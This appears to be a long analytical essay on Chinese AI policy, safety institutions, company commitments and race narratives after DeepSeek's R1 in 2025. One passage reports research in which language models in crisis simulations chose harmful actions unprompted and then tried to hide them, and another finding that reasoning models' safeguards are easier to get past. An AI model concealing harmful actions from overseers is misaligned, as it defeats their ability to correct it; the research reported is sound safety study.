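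Economists asked whether AI was making China richer. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University invoked the Solow paradox, named after the American economist Robert Solow, who observed in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Wu saw the same pattern in Chinese AI, where heavy investment had brought no improvement across the economy. In September the Tencent Research Institute, whose parent company sells AI, argued that much of the growth people attributed to AI came more from investment than from productivity. These doubts were about waste and disappointing returns, but other economists in Fu's survey were more concerned about jobs.

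Fu calls scepticism about language models the "prevailing consensus" among Chinese experts, but his evidence does not support this. He relies on a March 2023 survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which predates the release of China's first such chatbot, and he admits in a note that opinions may have changed since. He also cites Robin Li, who said in November 2023 that repeatedly developing new foundational models was a tremendous waste. But Li was selling his own model and would have gained from having fewer rivals. Fu's article shows that respected people could express doubts in print, but not how many others agreed with them.

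Worries about political control appear less often in his collection. In August the Ministry of State Security warned that "poisoned data" could make models mislead public opinion. Fu also connects this fear with Gao Wen's remark in March that only 1.3 per cent of the data in the world's large-model datasets is Chinese. The figure could equally support Zheng's complaint about competitiveness, since good Chinese models are harder to build without enough Chinese data. Fear of AI itself is rarer still, and the clearest example from 2025 is Andrew Yao's warning of "existential risks" in June. Most criticism after the DeepSeek celebration came from people who wanted China to use AI more sensibly or to compete better.

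### Travel, passports and investors

While officials were praising DeepSeek in public, foreign newspapers began to report restrictions on its staff. On 28 February the Wall Street Journal wrote that the authorities were telling China's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The newspaper cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter", according to The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025).

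The advice also covered American allies and sensitive industries such as robotics. According to RNZ's summary (2025), executives who had to travel were supposed to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. The Decoder adds that officials in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang gave clear instructions, though there was no formal ban. Dawn quotes a state television report from the same day that Xi had told the Politburo to improve security, including in AI, and to give "top priority" to political security. This is consistent with the account of the travel advice but does not confirm it.

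The newspaper also reported that Liang had declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February, but this is poor evidence of official pressure because he avoided publicity anyway. There is better evidence from 2024, when the founder of a different AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States on instructions from Beijing. Officials were therefore restricting some travel before R1.

In March, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information, an American technology publication, described stricter measures at the company itself in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Three people familiar with DeepSeek told them that its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two others said the Zhejiang government was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person. Singer and Sheehan add that the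 province had reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's employees. Some employees had reportedly handed over their passports because they knew things the state might classify as secret.

Later accounts left it unclear who had given the orders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear whether the restrictions came from the company or the authorities. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first said that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, then two sentences later attributed the confiscation to DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer. Most accounts repeated the same two reports, but a reader who found the story in several places might think that several journalists had confirmed it.

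Those reports are credible because they came from separate newsrooms and describe similar concerns, but all of their sources were anonymous and no published order supports them. The evidence for investor screening comes from two people. More sources described the travel restrictions, but the company could have introduced these itself, since it had commercial reasons to keep its best engineers away from rivals. Chinese officials can also make their wishes known privately, so an executive may restrict his staff without waiting for an order.

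The reported controls applied to people and money, and DeepSeek kept publishing its models through 2025. Early that year, ChinaTalk had asked whether the state would eventually stop publication, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a powerful future one might help somebody attack a city's electricity supply. Restricting the company while letting it publish seems contradictory, but it makes sense if the authorities were mainly trying to keep an advantage. Anyone can run a published model, but it does not contain everything its engineers know about building the next one.

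Officials later applied similar controls to more companies. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cited a Bloomberg report, again based on anonymous sources, that top researchers at other companies had to surrender their passports. The planning agency and other departments had also told several AI firms, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, not to accept American investment without clearance. The Next Web listed three fears behind the original travel advice, none of them about what AI might do by itself: leaks of technical information, American purchases of valuable technology and the detention of executives as bargaining chips.

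### Whether confidence brings control

In a paper published in July 2025, Singer and Sheehan theorize that Beijing loosens controls when it feels behind and tightens them when it feels strong, which would explain the combination of praise and restriction. They argue that the state of the economy also matters, because leaders who need growth can't risk frightening companies. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

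| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Large investments and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Roughly level with the United States in important areas | Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 | A crackdown on technology companies and new rules for algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022 | Milder rules for generative AI |
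| From early 2025 | Strong again, after R1 | Weak | Uncertain, with early signs of more control |

The theory fits the third period well, when regulators softened their draft rules within three months. It fits the first less well. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but between 2017 and 2020 the economy was growing quickly while leaders thought Chinese AI was behind. Policy was loose in those years, which suggests that confidence in the technology matters more than growth. That leaves only one period in which confidence clearly brought control, from 2020 to 2022. But Xi was also campaigning against inequality then, and the party wanted order around its centenary in 2021. Since these may also have contributed to the crackdown, it is weak evidence for a cycle.

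They cautiously predicted that renewed confidence would lead to new controls in the years after DeepSeek, though a weak economy might hold them back and an improvement would make tightening more likely. They cited the restrictions on DeepSeek as the most visible sign of a change. They also mentioned rules adopted in March that require labels on AI-generated content from September, and plans for a digital identity system that would give the state more information about users and companies less. The labelling rules are weak evidence of a change, because the deepfake rules of January 2023 already required labels on some material.

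By contrast, the government encouraged wider use of AI. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April, he warned of unprecedented risks but also called for "deep integration" between AI and industry, according to an official account translated by CSET (2025). The AI+ plan followed in August, and the October guidelines helped government offices use more AI while specifying how. Nothing in the record of 2025 is comparable to the $2.8 billion fine on Alibaba during the earlier crackdown. The economy was also still weak, so this mixture of control and encouragement fits the prediction. But Singer and Sheehan's theory could have accommodated almost any mixture that year, so the fit is weaker evidence for it.

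A simpler explanation for the restrictions is that Chinese officials wanted to protect DeepSeek's expertise. They had learned from American export controls that technology could be used as a weapon, and DeepSeek might lose its world-class engineers, or their knowledge, to the United States. This explains why the trip was cancelled in 2024, when, on Singer and Sheehan's timetable, Beijing still felt behind and should have been relaxing its control. It also explains why the restrictions focused on foreign travel and foreign money. Confidence may still have contributed, because leaders had to believe that DeepSeek's knowledge was valuable before they would protect it.

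Promotion and control can also happen at the same time. *Red Open Source* (Tomek, 2025), a master's thesis from Taiwan that compares DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, describes a flexible "guerrilla" style of policy in which the state keeps adjusting its rules to maintain a tension between innovation and political control. Tomek sees a basic contradiction between Maoist mass mobilisation and centralised censorship. This account fits 2025 better than a cycle of promotion and control does, because local governments were competing to install DeepSeek in the same weeks that its researchers were reportedly giving up their passports.

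Singer and Sheehan also give a more specific warning, which does not depend on the cycle. Chinese AI companies had been largely free to set their own policies on frontier safety, partly because the party took little notice of them. After DeepSeek, the party was taking notice, and the companies might be more hesitant to depart from what they thought it wanted.

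## 2025: what Chinese AI safety experts and institutions could say and do

There is little support for the claim that pride in DeepSeek left less room for warnings about AI. If it had, experts who had spoken of catastrophe might have fallen silent or lost their platforms, officials might have dropped safety from their documents, and the institutions that study it might have lost money or standing. Companies might also have done less about safety, and the public might have paid less attention to it. A fair comparison of the periods before and after January 2025 must exclude changes that had already begun. Well-known experts kept warning, and AI risk appeared in more official documents than before. The government put growth ahead of safety throughout 2025, but it had made that choice before R1. Companies did little about the most severe risks in either period.

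Much of the evidence comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and reports on it in an English-language newsletter. It also works with some of the institutions it covers and tends towards optimism. The summary of a Carnegie Council podcast with two of its staff, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), called the field "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". Concordia's interpretations are therefore worth checking against the documents it describes.

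### What experts said after R1

On 5 February 2025, a journal managed by People's Daily published an essay on AI and national security by Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University. He argued that the government should treat existential risks from AI as a matter of national security. He also wanted an institution to coordinate safety work between officials, companies and researchers, and mentioned the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model. Lu may well have written the essay before R1 was released, but the party journal's editors published it during the celebration of R1. In April he told an audience at Alibaba that existential risks were more critical than national and military risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

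Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, did not obviously soften his position either. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He was still warning of existential risks in June 2025, and in July he returned to the conference to discuss AI safety with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But Yao, whom Xi Jinping has praised in a public letter, can probably speak more safely than most scientists. The best way to test whether scientists were silenced would be to compare what many of them said in Chinese before and after R1, which nobody appears to have done.

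Researchers also continued to publish unwelcome results. *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), by a team that included Xu Wei of Tsinghua University, reported 14,400 simulations in which 12 leading language models made decisions during wars, pandemics and similar crises. Many of the models chose harmful actions without being told to and then tried to hide them. Those with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. *SafeMLRM* (2025), by researchers in China and Singapore, tested models that reason step by step, as R1 does, but also accept images. Attackers were about 37 per cent more likely to get past the safeguards of these models than of comparable models without step-by-step reasoning. Both papers reported risks in the kind of model the country was celebrating, though they were written for specialists. Two researchers at a think tank under the science ministry warned that AI could help people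 design bioweapons, and suggested registering the institutions and staff who work on dual-use technology of this kind.

There is less evidence on public attention. The best sign that pride displaced other subjects is that national rivalry was more prominent in Weibo posts about DeepSeek than in earlier research on ChatGPT. But the studies used different methods, and the topics people discussed for ChatGPT, such as privacy, were very different from the catastrophes that worry Yao. Chinese readers could still find material on those catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines how Chinese online media covered four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years, three of them published after R1. The Chinese summaries were urgent and credible, though they often avoided discussing rivalry with the United States and the party's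 control of AI.

### A Chinese counterpart to the foreign safety institutes

About three weeks after R1's release, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. They described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. The founding members were Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three laboratories (the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute) and two think tanks under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that Chinese state media covered the launch extensively.

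R1 cannot have inspired CnAISDA, whose founders had been working towards it since 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the institute's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Chinese scientists expressed enthusiasm for a national institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Over the following months, would-be hosts set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent China's institute. Because CnAISDA was formed as a network of existing bodies, the government did not have to choose among them. The timing of the launch still suggests that the leadership was not trying to keep talk of catastrophe away from the national triumph of R1, since it could easily have delayed an announcement that had been expected for months.

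The launch document called for countries to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This was a stronger position than some other governments took. When France and India announced their own institutes that winter, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

CnAISDA's capacity fell far short of its ambitions. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, and it tests new models itself. CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, although some of its members test models. Its relationship with the government was unclear at first. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister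 of foreign affairs who became its public champion, wrote that it had government support, and an official from the state planning agency later confirmed this publicly. Singer and colleagues suspect that China's leadership backed it mostly to gain a place in global discussions. It is hard to blame national pride for CnAISDA's lack of money, because it never had any to lose, but that lack suggests that frontier safety was a low priority.

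Its Chinese name reflects the same priority by putting "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order. The founders probably wanted to reassure an audience at home that they were not against growth. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had used this order in September 2024, when he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That month, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from the standards committee TC260, told regulators to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". Chinese safety experts already had to present their work as useful to development before DeepSeek released R1.

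DeepSeek may have influenced which positions Chinese safety experts defended. In an article on CnAISDA's launch, Fu disagreed with Bengio, who has warned that publishing the parameters of ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. This is a respectable argument, and many Western engineers share it. It also suited a country whose most admired model was open, where an expert who agreed with Bengio would have had to criticise the openness that people loved most about DeepSeek.

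The US government created another obstacle in March when it put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Ordinary conversation remained legal, but Elmgren and colleagues expect the listing to discourage contact, and contact with foreigners is CnAISDA's main purpose.

In July CnAISDA organised a plenary session at the Shanghai conference, with four Turing Award winners and more than 20 other experts. A deputy mayor and an official from the planning agency gave speeches. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also published a framework there for managing risks from frontier models, and used it to evaluate Chinese and foreign ones. Chinese institutions had done more than 40 safety evaluations by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's review of that year, *AI Safety in China*. But Elmgren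 and colleagues write that these institutions had paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception by AI systems or the spread of biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory now examined these dangers, using software from Britain's institute. The field was still far less developed than in the United States, but it had advanced during months when it should have retreated if the narrowing claim were right.

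### Safety in official documents

On 25 February 2025 the government published its first revision of the National Emergency Response Plan since 2005. The plan lists AI among the risks that officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and unusual events in finance. Three days later the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on "constructing a safer China". The official account placed AI under public security, next to disaster prevention, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and called for action before harm occurs. Xi also gave "top priority" to political security at this meeting.

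Both texts follow the Third Plenum of July 2024, which had grouped AI with the same kinds of risks. The plan replaces one from 2005 and would have taken a long time to write, so most of the work must have come before R1. Officials still had a month after R1's release to remove AI from the list if they thought it clashed with the enthusiasm for DeepSeek, but they left it in.

The Politburo session on 25 April, its first on AI since 2018, is better evidence because by then the leadership had watched DeepSeek spread through the country's offices and hospitals. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase Concordia AI had not seen the government use about AI before. He also asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, whereas the Third Plenum had only called for oversight of AI safety in general.

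But Xi did not say which risks he meant. He spent much of the speech on self-reliance in chips and software, government support and industrial uses. The account does not mention language models or general intelligence, and the scholar who lectured the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, specialises in computer vision. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership's thinking. The emergency measures fit what these experts want, but an official worried about fraud or cyberattacks could equally want them.

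The same caution applies to an April essay in the party magazine Qiushi by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. He wrote that AI was developing explosively and could reshape civilisation, and that advanced countries were maliciously trying to keep others from catching up. He asked for technology that was "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI reads this slogan as concern about losing control of AI, but the slogan's older meaning, Chinese control over the technology, better fits his complaint about foreign blockades.

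Technical standards are more specific. In January 2025 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a draft plan covering 24 existing and future standards. The draft lists loss of control as a subject for a new standard and proposes a guide to building "guardrails" against it, although Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. In March a committee under the industry ministry proposed further standards within two to three years, including standards on interpreting how models work and on the safety of AI agents. The January draft must have been largely finished before R1's release, but the March plan shows that work on safety standards continued afterwards.

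The best documentary evidence that the scope for AI safety work narrowed is Premier Li Qiang's Government Work Report of March 2025, which added "large models" to the country's economic priorities and did not mention AI safety. Concordia AI attributes the sharper focus on AI to DeepSeek and calls the omission unsurprising in a report about the economy. It also describes the signals from that year's legislative meetings as similar to those of 2024, so the omission does not look like a change. A senior drafter of Li's report told journalists that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety". The planning agency's report, presented at the same meetings, for the first time mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

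The national AI law is a similar case. In March the legislature's leaders promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, which meant a law was a long way off. But Singer and Sheehan date the retreat from a national law to the years after ChatGPT, when Beijing wanted its companies to catch up and chose to amend existing rules instead. Scholars could still propose one, and on 29 March a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of its model law, which would license high-risk uses of AI. The new version would also protect employees who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments. DeepSeek's success may have made legislators even less inclined to hurry, but the documents do not show this.

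On 26 July, at the Shanghai conference, China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 measures. A commentary in China Daily (2025) put "aligning AI with development goals" at the centre of its six principles and praised the plan above all for treating AI as a resource for global development. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, used similar language at home, writing in a January 2026 report that growth would last only if companies fitted a "safety core" into the "flywheel" of development. Chinese officials had made safety respectable by arguing that it helped the economy. That argument supports inexpensive measures, such as testing a hospital's chatbot, but it would be a poor one for stopping work on a profitable model that might be dangerous.

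### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, four weeks before releasing R1, DeepSeek signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. The other signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the model company Zhipu. Most accounts count 17 firms, but Singer and Sheehan give 16, probably because Zhipu had already signed a similar international pledge in Seoul that May, which left 16 firms new to such promises. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) uses both figures, apparently in this way.

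In commitments that are not legally binding, the firms promised to set up safety teams, manage risks from development to deployment, and test models by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promised to protect their data and computer systems, tell the public about their models' limitations, support research on frontier safety, and take suitable precautions when publishing open models.

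The Seoul pledge is also voluntary, but it asks companies to define the dangers they would not accept and to say what they would do if a model came close to posing them. The Chinese commitments do not include such red lines. Singer suggests that Beijing thought red lines would look too restrictive when it was trying to reassure an industry that still remembered the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. The firms signed before R1 was released, so pride in DeepSeek cannot explain the omission.

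CnAISDA's members published a revised version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in Shanghai in July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reproduces it in Chinese and English. The revision adds promises to cooperate internationally and to assess the risk of AI being abused in "frontier fields". It does not mention models that escape human control. Companies must set their own "realistic" baselines for risk. According to the introduction, safety measures will "support high-quality development".

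CAICT asked the companies that made these commitments to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Elmgren and colleagues considered it significant that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the July version. An unnamed reader commented below their article that the July text was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign. The reader also said that DeepSeek and other large firms had disclosed that month how they were carrying out the original commitments.

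The reader is probably right about the signatures. According to the text reproduced by Secrss, the framework is an initiative of CnAISDA's members, which are research bodies, and CAICT will work with signatory companies on "disclosure actions" and testing. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety. The only support for the claim about disclosures is the reader's word and a link to CAICT's website. Even if the claim is accurate, the companies were describing their own conduct, and the commitments did not require outside checks.

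Alibaba gave a fuller account in April 2025, in a chapter on safety published with a standards institute under the industry ministry. The company described pre-approved answers to common questions, filters for everything else, and an internal platform, Moyu, for simulating attacks on its models. Concordia AI welcomed this as rare openness from a major Chinese developer, but noted that Alibaba wrote mostly about complying with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

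Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the Seoul pledge during the Paris summit in February 2025, after DeepSeek had become famous. Elmgren and colleagues write that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled it by October, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. Singer and Sheehan expected companies to become more wary of departing from the party's wishes. That would not necessarily reduce their safety work, because a think tank under a government ministry was asking them to do more of it, but they might do little beyond what the ministry asks.

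### Whether "safety" means censorship

On 30 July 2025, days after the Shanghai conference, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, published *How China Sees AI Safety*. It criticised Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Jack Clark of the American company Anthropic, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville thought they were mistaking a system of political control for a shared concern about catastrophe.

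Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025, to take effect in November. They require developers to filter training data and to test each model with at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top their list of 31 risks. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, which treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of extremism. Ten of the 17 firms that signed the December commitments had contributed to the standards. Colville concluded that the standards probably show what these companies meant by safety.

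He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named no programmes and praised the government's work. Alibaba's suggested some, but added official ones and remarks about national unity. Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had a democratisation process when asked about it.

Colville is right about the binding rules, since the tests that a public chatbot must pass before launch are largely political. Concordia AI's review of 2024 likewise describes the registration process as close to a licensing system that checks for content, discrimination and "other domestic Chinese concerns". In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng of Concordia AI distinguishes binding regulations from softer measures such as voluntary standards. Chinese companies face legal consequences for their chatbots' answers about Taiwan,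 but their work on loss of control relies mostly on voluntary commitments.

His inference about the December commitments is weaker. A company can help to write censorship rules and still worry about bioweapons, and Colville acknowledges that Chinese firms have their own varying safety tests. The revised commitments mention testing a model's reasoning and decisions, and its performance in areas such as medicine, finance and law. None of this has much to do with Uyghur culture. But the promise to do red teaming is so loose that a firm could largely satisfy it with the regulator's 2,000 questions, so we can't tell from the commitments alone what the companies meant.

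The Carnegie researchers had partly answered Colville in advance. Sheehan's 2024 account of *anquan* leaves room for concern about severe risks to grow while political control continues. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues, without mentioning Colville, pointed to the Shanghai laboratory's tests for deception and dangerous weapons. These tests are good evidence that some Chinese institutions mean the same thing by safety as Western researchers do, but they do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba does. Elmgren and colleagues also acknowledge that Chinese policy puts growth ahead of frontier safety.

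*Guided Intelligence*, a report Colville later co-wrote with Yang and colleagues, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, lists "international signaling on AI safety" among the ways China carries out its AI strategy. That fairly describes part of CnAISDA's work, but it fits Lu Chuanying's essay badly, since Lu was writing in Chinese for readers of a party journal. The regulator had also been preparing the standards since at least February 2024, so "safety" already meant primarily political control well before R1.

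### A gloomy speech at Wuzhen

In November 2025 DeepSeek made one of the year's bleakest public forecasts. The company had kept out of sight since Liang Wenfeng's appearance with Xi in February. At the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen, in DeepSeek's home province, the heads of five other celebrated Hangzhou firms appeared on stage together, while Liang sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli.

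Chen expected a "honeymoon period" of three to five years in which people would use AI to solve harder and harder problems. In five to ten years it would start to replace some workers, and in ten to twenty it might do most human work and destabilise society. He said technology companies should be "evangelists" for AI in the first stage, "whistle-blowers" who tell people which jobs and skills are in danger in the second, and "guardians" who keep humans safe and help to rebuild the social order in the third. In his view, earlier machines had been tools of human intelligence, but AI could become intelligent in its own right and surpass people, so it might not create enough new jobs to replace the old ones. He added that he was not being alarmist. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) gives the longest account.

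Feng Ji, the games producer who had linked DeepSeek to national destiny in January, spoke at the same session. He said Chinese users respond to a genuinely good Chinese product with a pride that far exceeds its intrinsic value. Speakers could evidently discuss national pride and warn about AI at the same event, even on a platform the government had provided.

Chen's remarks attracted attention, partly because DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. Business Today's *DeepSeek returns after year-long silence, researcher warns of AI's threat* (2025) led with the danger to jobs and quoted him as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society. Neither report mentions a rebuke from officials, but both appeared almost immediately and in English, so they are poor evidence of how Chinese readers or leaders reacted.

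Chen also stayed within limits that suited the company and its hosts. He put the worst dangers at least a decade away and mostly described them as unemployment and disorder, which the party already worries about. In the published accounts of the speech, he did not ask for new laws, describe any safety tests or suggest that DeepSeek should slow down. He also repeated Liang's goal of building artificial general intelligence.

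## 2025: did China tell its own version of the race story?

Many Americans argue against slowing AI down on the grounds that China would not slow down either. If Chinese officials and experts had begun to say the same about the United States after DeepSeek, people in both countries would have been using the other's speed to justify their own. Chinese safety experts would also have found it harder to argue for restraint, because they could expect to hear that it helped the Americans.

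A race narrative presents AI as a contest between nations that one side must win. Two such narratives mirror each other only if people in each country name the other country as the rival, cite its speed as a reason to hurry, and treat caution as a loss. Rivalry alone is not enough, since countries compete in shipbuilding without concluding that safety rules mean conceding to a rival.

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke the order because it "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes this among many similar arguments by American officials and executives. Chinese speakers seldom combined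 all three elements in this way.

### Rivalry, haste and the cost of caution

Chinese commentators readily named the United States as the rival. ThePrint reported that Qian Yaxu, a lecturer at Southwest Jiaotong University, said AI would decide the competition between the two countries and that China had a strong chance of winning. Xinmin Weekly wrote that the global AI race had become an arms race in computing power, with attention on China and the United States. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, wrote in March that DeepSeek's entry into an American-led field had set off global competition and made AI a key geopolitical bargaining chip. American chip controls were already more than two years old by then, which makes his order of events odd.

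The word "race" proves little by itself. Peng (2026) used it in *The Complementary in the Competitive*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review whose title stresses what the two countries can offer each other.

It is harder to find Chinese public figures who gave American speed as a reason to hurry. Zhou Hongyi of the security company Qihoo 360, whose "AI Avengers" had grouped competing companies into one national side, came closest. In *2025 a crucial year for AI applications* (2025), a March article for China Daily, he wrote that the United States had adopted an "All in AI" strategy to dominate the industry and that China, too, had expedited its development. He did not say that one caused the other, but readers could easily infer it. He also argued, according to Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of Global Times, that open source had let China "overtake on the bend", a common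 Chinese phrase for passing a leader when the course changes.

Zhou's other remarks fit a race less well. In November 2024 he had said that Chinese companies should build specialised models and not simply follow OpenAI, according to Yicai's *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path* (2024). When some American agencies banned DeepSeek in February, he said the bans showed ignorance of technology, and cited a founder of the American platform Hugging Face on how open-source software crosses borders. Global Times' *US' ban on DeepSeek shows ignorance of technology* (2025) reported this on 6 February, little more than a week after his Avengers reference. In March he told Global Times that large models were a "double-edged sword". His company also stood to profit from both enthusiasm and fear, because it had begun to put DeepSeek's models into its security products,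 as Defense One notes.

Zhou made his clearest race argument more than a year later. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) reports that, at a cybersecurity conference in June 2026, he called Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find weaknesses in software, the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI era. He said China needed its own system for attack and defence, and pitched his company's product. He was plainly urging haste because of a rival's progress.

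Military commentators had high hopes for DeepSeek, but mainly because of what it might do for China. In the remarks Defense One quotes, Xu Bingjun praised its usefulness and low cost and did not mention American progress.

Chinese security writers did count slow AI development as a danger. In December 2024, the head of an office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI, the risks it covers include developing more slowly than other countries, as well as deepfakes, cyberattacks and social disruption. But the essay also rejects "development first, governance later" as untenable and recommends measures against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It appeared before DeepSeek released R1, so it is not evidence of DeepSeek's effect.

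The slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security also predates R1. Zheng Yongnian probably came closest to treating caution as a setback for China in February 2025, when he called for looser rules so that the country could keep its talent and catch up with the United States. But China's binding rules on chatbots were mostly about political content, so relaxing them would have removed little protection against severe risks. Trump was blunter in the summer of 2026. Asked about safety controls on American models, he said he did not want restrictions that meant "we come in second to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026).

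### American alarm as good news

Chinese readers took much of their evidence that DeepSeek mattered from the alarm in the United States. After R1's success, technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", and Trump called the news a "wakeup call". "Americans are anxious" was soon trending on Weibo, along with a hashtag about DeepSeek overtaking ChatGPT in the American app store. ThePrint quotes a commentator who contrasted a calm China at the start of its holiday with an anxious United States. It also quotes Zhou Zhimin, a fund manager, who thought DeepSeek's popularity had relieved worries at home while adding to panic among big American companies.

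The same contrast lasted well after the holiday. On 24 February Xinmin Weekly wrote that DeepSeek had made Silicon Valley panic. Wang Xingfu wrote that the Chinese public had received an education in AI on an unprecedented scale, while Americans in the industry and the markets had received a "fright". Both accounts simplified the American reaction. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Trump had also called DeepSeek's methods "good because you don't have to spend as much money".

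Foreign journalists and analysts then reported on the celebration. Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025) appeared on 30 January, and in March Fortune (2025) contrasted American "unease" with Chinese "glee". Defense One, which writes for American military readers, opened its article with the crowds and banners in Liang Wenfeng's home village. It then cited Hu Xijin's claim that American sanctions had failed to stop China, and ended with an "accelerating AI arms race". The article also suggests that what both countries believe about DeepSeek may matter as much as what it can do. This is a sensible warning, but the article may reinforce those beliefs by presenting patriotic banners to defence readers as part of an arms race.

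The circle would be complete if someone in China cited such foreign accounts as a reason to go faster, but no single statement can be shown to have gone all the way around. Hu's comments come closest. He was responding to American controls and falling American share prices, and Bloomberg and then Defense One brought his words to readers abroad. But no Chinese official or commentator is known to have used the Defense One article to call for more speed, and no American official is known to have acted on what Hu wrote.

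Alexandr Wang was the chief executive of Scale AI, an American company with military contracts. On 21 January 2025 he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". A month later Xinmin Weekly attributed to him the opinion that DeepSeek had brought the global AI race into a new era of efficiency, and used this to argue that America's technological barriers were giving way.

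The two governments' policies form a more complete loop than the rhetoric does. In a 2017 plan, China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. An American official cited that ambition when Washington restricted chip exports in 2022, and Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that practically every briefing to Congress still mentions the plan. Chinese writers then used the chip controls to explain why the country needed its own technology and why DeepSeek deserved so much praise. Sacks, in turn, used DeepSeek to argue against regulation. Most of this loop existed before R1, and the Chinese text that did most to start it was the 2017 plan rather than a patriotic post.

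### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

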